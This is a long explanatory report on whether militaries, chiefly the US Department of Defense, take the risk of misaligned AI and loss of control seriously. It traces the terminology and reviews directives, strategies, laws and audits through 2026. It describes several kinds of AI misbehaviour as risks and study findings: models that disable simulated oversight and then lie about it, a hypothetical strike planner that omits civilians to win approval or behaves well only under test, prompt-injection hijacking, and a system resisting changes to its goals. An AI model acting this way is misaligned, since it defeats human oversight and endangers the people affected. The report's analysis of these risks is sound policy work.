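# Do militaries take the risk of unfriendly AI seriously, and how much of their work is secret?

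## What unfriendly AI means, and what would count as taking it seriously

Unfriendly AI is an older name for a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human interests. Researchers now usually call such a system misaligned. They most fear loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Futurists and computer scientists developed the idea. It is relevant to armed forces because they are putting AI into intelligence work, planning and weapons, and because they already own the weapons an uncontrolled system could use to do the most damage.

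It is hard to find out whether militaries treat the danger as real, because much of their work is secret and people in defence use the same few words for quite different worries. The public record is also mostly American, and much of the American material concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.

### From unfriendly to misaligned

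The term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Film villains such as Skynet were "unFriendly" by this standard. So was a machine that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computer hardware. *Unfriendly artificial intelligence*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum website, states that a system's goals need not be opposed to ours for it to be lethal. Yudkowsky thought that most forms of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction.

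*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, uses a car factory to explain why a machine with a harmless goal might resist the people who built it. An AI there has the fixed, supreme goal of painting cars green. When the managers decide they want red cars, the AI predicts that if they change its goal, its future self will paint cars red. That is a bad result by its present goal, so it tries to stop them. The essay treats this failure as avoidable if designers build the system from the start to regard its goals as possibly mistaken. Armies are used to buying what the essay calls tools, which do whatever the person holding them likes, rather than minds, which can have purposes of their own.

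Soares and Fallenstein (2014) generalized the argument in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability, would have reason to take resources people now use, deceive its operators and resist correction. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This term became standard, and by the end of 2015 Yudkowsky (2015), in *Friendly AI*, was calling his own phrase an old term. It is unclear who coined "AI alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum discussion, traces it to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but a contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell in person, and he denied coining it.

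According to a reader's comment on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reason for the change was that the ordinary meaning of "friendly" confused people. The confusion would be worse among soldiers, who use "friendly" to mean their own side, so an officer who hears of "unfriendly AI" may well think it means the enemy's AI.

Current definitions distinguish misalignment, which concerns a system's goals, from loss of control, which is a situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the scientific evidence, describes AI systems as misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Loss of control means that systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, a system must be capable of undermining human control and have a tendency to use that capability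 harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. A misaligned system that a technician can switch off is therefore still under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that a malfunction could also cause a loss of control without any misalignment.

Some writers use the term much more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose it to AI far below the level of superintelligence. That is a fair point about control in general. But military staffs exist to keep control of campaigns, so by this definition every army already takes loss of control seriously, which leaves the question about unfriendly AI unaddressed.

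Stix and colleagues found the phrase "loss of control" in US defence texts about enemies seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command systems. A search for the phrase in military documents will therefore turn up many results, most of them unrelated to an AI's aims. Stix and colleagues also propose a scale that helps in interpreting the relevant ones. Deviations, the lowest level, cause some harm, but people can contain them fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A military might plan carefully for bounded loss of control and never consider the strict kind.

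### Four dangers in one strike planner

An AI that helps plan air strikes might read intelligence reports and drone video, propose targets, and pick a weapon and a time for each, with officers approving or rejecting its plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the harms from AI partly by who, if anyone, means to do wrong. This method works well for the strike planner, with one addition to cover the enemy.

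Misalignment could begin in training. Suppose the developers wanted good plans but rewarded the planner whenever an officer approved a plan. The planner may learn that officers turn down plans that mention a family on the second floor, and start leaving the family out. This differs from a mistake because the planner has correct information about the building. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias picked up in training as well as a calculated lie. A more capable planner might behave well only when it recognises a test. Researchers have already seen parts of this in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false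 statements about having done so.

A reliability failure can happen without the system having any aim. For example, snow might change the look of a road and lead the planner to mark a lorry as a missile launcher. Such errors on unfamiliar inputs are common in image recognition, and one specialist told Undark, for an article on the Pentagon's use of AI, that such systems are "brittle and unreliable". The consequences can be as terrible as those of misalignment, even though the planner was not working towards them.

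In misuse, the bad intent comes from a person. Shah and colleagues define it as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. This definition fits weapons poorly, because a strike planner is meant to help cause harm. In a military setting, misuse has to mean harm outside lawful orders, such as when a colonel preparing a coup has the planner draw up a target list of opposition politicians. Even with that definition, a private company that built the underlying model may disagree with the armed forces about which uses are misuse.

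Another risk is that the enemy has better AI. The planner does everything its owners want, but the other side has one that finishes in two minutes what theirs does in an hour. Neither side's AI has gone wrong. Shah and colleagues have no category for this, though their "structural risks" come close. Those are harms that arise from the interaction of several parties and that better behaviour by any one person or system would not have prevented. The worry is as old as the term "unfriendly AI". Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that if society outlawed AI research, the most advanced project would more likely belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety.

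These dangers call for different and sometimes opposite remedies, so it matters which one a military has in mind. Greater capability fixes many reliability failures, and Shah and colleagues list it among the remedies for AI mistakes. But loss of control requires systems much more capable than today's, so an air force that buys a more capable planning system may reduce one danger and increase the other. Ordinary testing works well for finding errors, but less well on a system that can tell when it is being tested. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, whose access its owners restrict and whose actions they monitor. Militaries already treat people with access to secrets in much the same way. Fear of an enemy's advantage makes all these remedies harder to apply, because it pushes militaries to hurry.

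Requiring an officer to approve each strike can be too slow against a fast enemy, and it is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A tired officer with eighty plans to approve is in a similar position. If everyone ends up approving everything, people have given up control without a machine taking it. The report calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active loss of control.

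Real cases will mix the four. An enemy could hijack the planner by planting hidden instructions in a document it reads, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. At headquarters, the result might look exactly like misalignment. Even so, an official promise to keep AI safe, reliable or under human control bears on unfriendly AI only if its writers had in mind a system that competently pursues an aim nobody gave it.

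### Four degrees of seriousness

"Seriously" also needs defining. An institution can respond to a risk at four levels, and each level requires a different kind of evidence.

| Degree | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | Individual officers or officials think the risk is real | Whether they can do anything about it |
| 2. Naming | A strategy, order, law or manual names the risk | Whether anyone has to act on it |
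| 3. Resources | The institution assigns staff and money to it | Whether their findings change any decision |
| 4. Cost | The institution accepts a delay or gives up a capability because of it | Whether it would do so again at a higher price |

Nuclear weapons provide an example of the fourth degree. For much of the 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1968 one of them crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice, and the United States soon stopped the flights. It gave up a real military capability because of the risk of an accident. The decision was easier because missiles had by then taken over much of the bombers' work and the accident had already happened. To guard against loss of control of AI, an institution would have to give up capability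 before the first disaster, on evidence that is still in dispute.

A military can easily take the risk seriously at one degree but not at the next. A general may worry about runaway AI while no document in their command mentions it. A national strategy may include a sentence on loss of control while no office gets a budget for it. A safety team may have thirty people and good equipment, yet the strike planner may enter service on schedule regardless of what they find. A military can also meet a later degree without meeting an earlier one. Engineers sometimes keep a system off a network out of caution, though no policy requires it, which is a small sacrifice at the fourth degree with nothing at the second.

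At every level of seriousness, the evidence also has to concern the specific danger. If an army holds back its AI planner for six months because it keeps mistaking lorries for launchers, the delay is evidence of concern about reliability, not misalignment. The reason for a decision matters as much as the decision, and outsiders often cannot see the reason.

A military can take the risk seriously without agreeing with Yudkowsky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts consider loss of control implausible, because they expect AI never to develop the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A defence ministry that assigned capable people to study the question for a year and reached the same view would have met the third degree. A ministry that dismissed the idea as science fiction without investigating it would not have met even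 the first, whether or not it later turned out to be right. A low probability is a weak reason not to investigate, since militaries spend most of their time preparing for wars that never happen.

### Secrecy, and who builds the models

American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm its release could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see a document, a reader needs both a clearance at the right level and a reason connected with their job. For the most sensitive work, the government sets up special access programmes, which admit only people on a named list. It may refuse to acknowledge that such a programme exists, and for a few of them, it tells only a handful of members of Congress. A president may also publish an order or a strategy with a classified annex containing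 further instructions, so outsiders cannot tell from the public part whether the annex covers loss of control at length or leaves it out.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, fit this system badly. The US government paid for the atomic bomb, the spy satellite and the stealth aircraft, and kept them secret from the start. Private companies now build most frontier models, largely for civilian customers, and armed forces buy or adapt them. The companies withhold a good deal of information for commercial reasons, but most of the leading ones test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, and Chin and colleagues count Meta, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI among those whose safety policies address the risk. So a large part of what is known about deceptive or disobedient models is public. Military secrecy mainly covers what happens after the sale: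 which networks a model runs on, what it may do there without approval, and how often officers overrule it. Unfortunately, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling these things first, because nobody yet understands well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

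## What strategies, orders and laws say about losing control of AI

Official texts can show whether a military has named the risk, which is the second of the four degrees of seriousness, and occasionally whether it has committed people or money. American officials have written many texts about AI and weapons since 2012, and nearly all of them deal with machines that do something nobody intended. Very few distinguish a machine that has broken from one that is competently pursuing the wrong aim. The same clause usually covers both a planner that mistakes a lorry for a launcher and one that leaves out the family on the second floor.

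### Unintended behaviour, 2012 to 2024

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the oldest of these texts still in force. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further human involvement. The directive permits such weapons, but programmes to build them must pass a review by senior officials, and the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition.

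The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the directive's purpose was to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The possible causes listed in the directive include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyber attacks. These are reliability failures and sabotage. In the 2012 text, "loss of control" means unauthorised people taking over the weapon.

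Still, the rule covers more than its drafters probably had in mind. An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, whatever went wrong in the machine. The rule therefore covers a weapon that hits the wrong target because of a faulty sensor, and also one that picks its own targets in pursuit of a mistaken goal. A weapon of the second kind would be hard to identify before it fired, because the directive relies mainly on realistic testing, and a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

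The Pentagon's research office once asked directly about AGI. It consulted JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised on defence since about 1960. They replied in January 2017 with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, which said that the supposed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They traced these fears to AGI, which they considered a small field with more publicity than results, and advised the Pentagon to keep its own AGI research modest. They were more worried about deep learning, the technique behind today's models, because nobody knew how to verify a neural network the way engineers verify ordinary software. They thought this might keep such systems out of lethal weapons.

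The Pentagon deserves some credit for asking a real question and having capable people consider it. They answered no, arguing that the fears did not match the directions in which AI was advancing fastest at the time. That premise has since failed. Several of the companies that build frontier models now say they aim to build AGI or something beyond it.

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off when the systems show unintended behaviour. This principle covers unintended behaviour from any cause, so it is broader than the list of causes in Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 revision brought the principles into the rules for weapons. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the revision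 lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group, but no major new limits.

The governable principle relies on an off switch, which is a good remedy for systems that don't resist being turned off. It doesn't address the kind of system that Soares and Fallenstein feared, which resists correction, but this gap hardly mattered for the systems of 2020.

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued in October 2024, came closer to addressing loss of control. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, to test frontier models from willing companies before release. The testers were to check whether a model could be misused to help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They were also to check whether it could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development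 of other models with such abilities, either of which might help a system get out of human control. An accompanying framework forbade agencies to remove people from the steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

By the end of 2024, one presidential text had called for AI to be tested for something close to loss of control. It assigned civilians to run these tests on commercial products. The rules for the military's own systems still mostly concerned errors, bias and misuse.

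### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) on January 9, 2026. It was one of three memoranda from that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

In six pages, Hegseth orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Seven projects are to set the pace. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, so these agents would do roughly the strike planner's job. Another project, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff at all classification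 levels. A simulation project is called Ender's Foundry, presumably after *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who fights a real war that he thinks is a game.

Throughout the six pages, the danger Hegseth describes is that an enemy will have better AI, and he repeatedly calls the matter a race. He tells the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, to rank projects by speed and impact and to report on how fast they deploy. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. He also orders a benchmark for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to keep out models with ideological "tuning". A test of truthfulness could in principle catch an AI planner that conceals the presence of the family on the second floor, but Hegseth's complaint is about diversity policies and social ideology.

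Several of the orders affect how well the Pentagon could guard against a misaligned model, whatever their purpose. The newest models must be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying them. Companies test their models before release, so the Pentagon has those 30 days to learn how each new model behaves on military networks, with military tools and data. That is a short time, because a model with access to targeting systems has opportunities it never had in a company's laboratory.

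Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are department policy rather than law, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of them to speed up a programme. It has this power only on paper, and using it to skip a weapons review would be a bold step. Still, a safeguard offers more protection if Congress wrote it into law, because the board cannot waive it.

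The strategy is unclear about whether it treats testing as an obstacle. Hegseth wrote that the department "must eliminate blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this orders the department to remove whatever slows testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the listed items are themselves the obstacles. Under either reading the purpose is faster fielding, and nothing else on the page would support a tester who found a reason to wait six months.

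The sentence that has drawn the most attention comes under the heading "Speed Wins". Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the department has to accept this. An AI researcher would take "imperfect alignment" to mean models whose goals are slightly off. A Pentagon official might take the sentence as an instruction to start before everybody has signed off, because people in large bureaucracies often use "aligned" to mean that offices agree.

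The rest of the document supports the official's reading. Hegseth uses "aligned" when he describes the strategy as consistent with the president's AI Action Plan, and "aligns" when he tells the CDAO to bring existing guidance into line with his orders. The paragraph containing the sentence is about cycle times and adoption rates, not how models behave. But the strategy is about AI, and when it was written "alignment" had been the standard word for the problem for a decade. The next paragraph is about frontier models, and staff who knew the field well enough to write a 30-day update rule surely knew how the phrase would sound. They may also have meant something in between, the tuning that companies use to make models refuse certain requests, since Hegseth attacks usage restrictions on the following page.

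The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy later in 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, which describes the lesser risk as "imperfect alignment in these systems". If the words "in these systems" reflect the Navy's text, the Navy thought of alignment as a property of AI, but they may be the reporter's gloss. The Decoder also places the passage within a "Wartime Approach" to risk assessments and organisational hurdles, where a remark about offices that fail to agree would fit too. The Navy's version is therefore only weak evidence that the original sentence refers to AI alignment.

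Neither reading is a sign of concern about misalignment. If Hegseth meant AI alignment, he named the danger but judged it a smaller risk than delay. If he meant agreement between offices, the strategy does not mention misalignment at all. The first reading would suggest that someone weighed the danger before accepting it, but a single ambiguous phrase is poor evidence of that.

The White House was more cautious than Hegseth in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which he cites as authority. It acknowledged that even developers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, which makes the models hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a programme on interpreting and controlling AI. Hegseth adopted the plan's ambition for dominance but left this part out.

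GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder, which draws on Business Insider. Hegseth also ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use", a demand that soon led to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and most of it is about adopting AI quickly. Agencies must remove barriers to AI and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". NSPM-11 also rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework with the nuclear rule. A statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 defence act still supports requiring human action to carry out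 a president's nuclear decisions, but it is weaker than a prohibition.

Yet NSPM-11 also comes closer to defining AI alignment than any other order on military AI. Trump requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each word. Reliable and robust systems keep working, even in unfamiliar conditions such as snow on the road. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct a system, much as in the 2020 principle. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.

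That last definition covers a system's objectives as well as its outputs. If the strike planner had learned to seek officers' approval instead of good plans, it would fall short on steerability even while all its plans happened to be good. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, which would include work on AI alignment.

The same passage also orders that no company or adversary should be able to disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. The concern here is that the government could lose control to its supplier. The military's fear is reasonable, since no commander wants a company to switch off planning software during a battle. But a company's ability to withdraw its model is also a safeguard. If Anthropic or Google found, a month after release, that a model quietly sabotaged certain tasks, it would need the government's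 cooperation to repair the copies in military use. That may be the right arrangement for a democracy, but it works only if somebody in the government understands the company's warning.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance and lost or leaked data, and gives malfunctions and attacks as examples. A system that pursues the wrong objective very well doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The term appears nowhere else in the public text. Perhaps the drafters needed it for the classified annex that Trump ordered at the same time, or it was left over from an earlier draft.

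Outside readers argued mostly about speed and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first" to adoption first. EPIC, a privacy organisation, is more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* gives the more favourable view of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and singles out the order to update Directive 3000.09.

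Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days for that update and required a review every year afterwards. The directive applies to weapons, and the strike planner is not obviously a weapon, since it only proposes strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, systems like the planner would face the review that now applies to autonomous drones. Just Security, a law and policy journal, recommends tighter definitions rather than an overhaul.

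The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, 2026. The update was still pending in late July, and the press does not seem to have reported a new version by early December. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it could have finished a revision without announcing it. It could not lawfully have hidden a revision from Congress for long, because the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

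A Pentagon official has described the existing directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true in practice, but the directive doesn't require it. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human involvement, and explains how to get them approved.

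On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could well catch a misaligned model before it reaches a military network, but the commitments Reuters describes apply only to the companies and don't cover how an air force uses a model after buying it.

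The accord's title could mislead readers, because an executive order issued the same day tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In official US documents from then on, the term no longer implies anything smarter than people. A Pentagon plan for the safe use of Super Intelligence may therefore be about ordinary software, such as a program that files travel claims.

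### What Congress has required

Congress, unlike a secretary or president, can write rules that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. It began doing so in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. These annual acts authorise the Pentagon's activities, and Congress also uses them to pass a great deal of defence policy.

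Section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up a cross-department team under the CDAO by June 2026 to assess its AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common framework, with standards for performance, testing, documentation and security that focus on reliability. A good framework might include tests for deception or for models that behave differently when watched, but the team could also satisfy the section with a thorough checklist for accuracy and cyber security.

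Section 1535 is far more unusual. It creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The section came from a bill by Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The mandate, quoted by the trade publication DefenseScoop (2025), requires the committee to write policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of AI more advanced than anything that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

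Eight years after JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its interest in AGI modest, Congress ordered two of the Pentagon's most senior officials to prepare for it. The mandate does not clearly require the committee to study loss of control. "Risk mitigation" could mean preventing an AGI from deceiving its operators or preventing China from getting one first, and the committee's duties include studying what adversaries might do with such systems. The committee could therefore claim to have fulfilled its mandate even if it discussed only China. Still, it would be hard to write a serious policy for governing AGI without asking whether people could control it. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the law dissolves it at the end of that year.

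Senators went further in their draft for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026, five days after NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the details. The draft would turn the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law. Autonomous weapons and military AI would need a way for people to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

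The records and the repository may be more useful against unfriendly AI than the off switch. An approval-seeking planner's records would show buildings whose occupants appear in the source data but are missing from the plan. One such case could look like a glitch, but forty in a repository, from different bases, would look like a tendency. Aviation authorities similarly learned to spot faults by collecting near misses as well as crashes.

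The ideas came mostly from Democrats. The draft largely follows a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes much of another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, so concern about control is not confined to one party. Enthusiasm isn't either, since the same draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals have a similar pairing, with a section on rapid deployment of AI models directly before one on updating the policy for autonomous systems.

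The firmest rule in the Senate draft would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would protect against misalignment, error and enemy hijacking alike, because it does not depend on finding out what is wrong with the machine. It would also give up a capability, though no American commander is known to want it. Four members of Congress from both parties sought the same ban in 2023 without success.

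The draft would ban AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but not from helping to prepare that decision. It does not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, and it does not cover the systems that warn of an attack. A president with ten minutes to act on radar data sorted by an AI would still make the decision in person, but might have very little left to decide. The ban would allow this, which would be the most dangerous form of passive loss of control.

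The nuclear rule was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its own defence bill on July 22, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. That text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. The committee approved the ban in June, but the negotiated version may not include it, since negotiators regularly drop or soften what one chamber proposed.

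### Do the safety clauses count for much?

There is a good case that these texts show real concern. Although Trump's government is devoted to accelerating AI, he required systems to be steerable and controllable, defined both words sensibly, and made them a research priority. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeats both words in its opening summary. Trump also gave agencies 120 days to write standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks, work that control depends on. Congress put AGI on the agenda of two of the most powerful people in the Pentagon. A government can also want AI quickly and still care about its dangers, just as air forces want new aircraft quickly but ground them when the engines fail.

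A sceptic could point out that the orders are clearer about speed than about control, which matters when the two conflict. An official who must field a new model within 30 days but has doubts about how it behaves gets clear instructions only about the deadline. Hegseth backed speed with numerical targets, monthly reports and a board with waiver powers. Control is described only in general terms, and the directive that should turn those terms into rules for weapons appears to be late. Under the Senate draft, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to check whether autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

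Formally, a presidential memorandum outranks a secretary's strategy, and Trump told agencies to revise their policies to match his memorandum, NSPM-11. A model that nobody can steer should therefore not enter service, however fast it arrives. In practice, deployment speed is likely to get more attention than steerability, because officials attend to what their superiors measure. Programme managers must report deployment speed to their superiors every month. They have no such figure for steerability, and can't produce one until the agencies settle how to measure it. The agencies' test methods were due for White House review in early October 2026. Trump allowed the agencies to classify them, and asked for publication only "where appropriate".

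## Staff, money and research programmes for AI safety in the Pentagon

Once the agencies settle how to measure steerability, the Pentagon will need staff to run the tests, read the results and sometimes tell a programme manager to wait. Whether it has such staff is a question of resources, the third degree of seriousness. The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and can question officials whom journalists rarely reach.

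### Three people for Responsible AI

In 2024 senators asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out its policies on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which it calls Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, draws on the department's guidance, interviews with officials and a survey of ten of its components. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online summary of the audit, the ten were five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each component answered questions about one of its uses of AI, such as automatic target recognition.

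Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance. The answers about particular systems were less reassuring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and four said their offices had not identified their system's operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment.

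Monitoring matters most for a system like the approval-seeking strike planner, whose omissions would show only over many plans. But "don't know" is a milder answer than "no", and some of these systems may have been too new for anyone to have decided when the survey was done in the summer of 2025. GAO also warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials thought the real number was probably higher.

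Since 2021 the Pentagon has had a Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from different components are supposed to compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at the CDAO, the central AI office, told GAO that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. At least the second was safety work, so the gap was not entirely due to neglect.

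Officials from four components told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap in the council's meetings that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to find out what others had already tried. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

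The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three of them (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. That restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the CDAO, whose head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

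More than three people in the Pentagon work on safe AI, because the central office writes guidance and the components carry it out with their own staff. Nobody seems able to give the total. GAO's earlier audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. The commitment is weak because GAO set no completion date and Pentagon officials had said they did not expect to hire. As of May 2026 the Pentagon had also not carried out older GAO recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering it to do so.

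Even a full team of ten might not work on misalignment. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring while "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". The 2022 plan likewise presents Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy. This work could still catch a deceptive model, since someone monitoring the model's outputs may notice deception even if looking for it isn't part of their job. But the audit is evidence about the Pentagon's general capacity to check its AI, and only indirect evidence about its interest in systems with the wrong aims.

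Two complaints from the survey are more relevant to the problem. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The Marine Corps responded to the survey before that announcement, and the CDAO may have supplied the tools since. If it has not, the newest models are now on the networks where the Marines are least able to check them.

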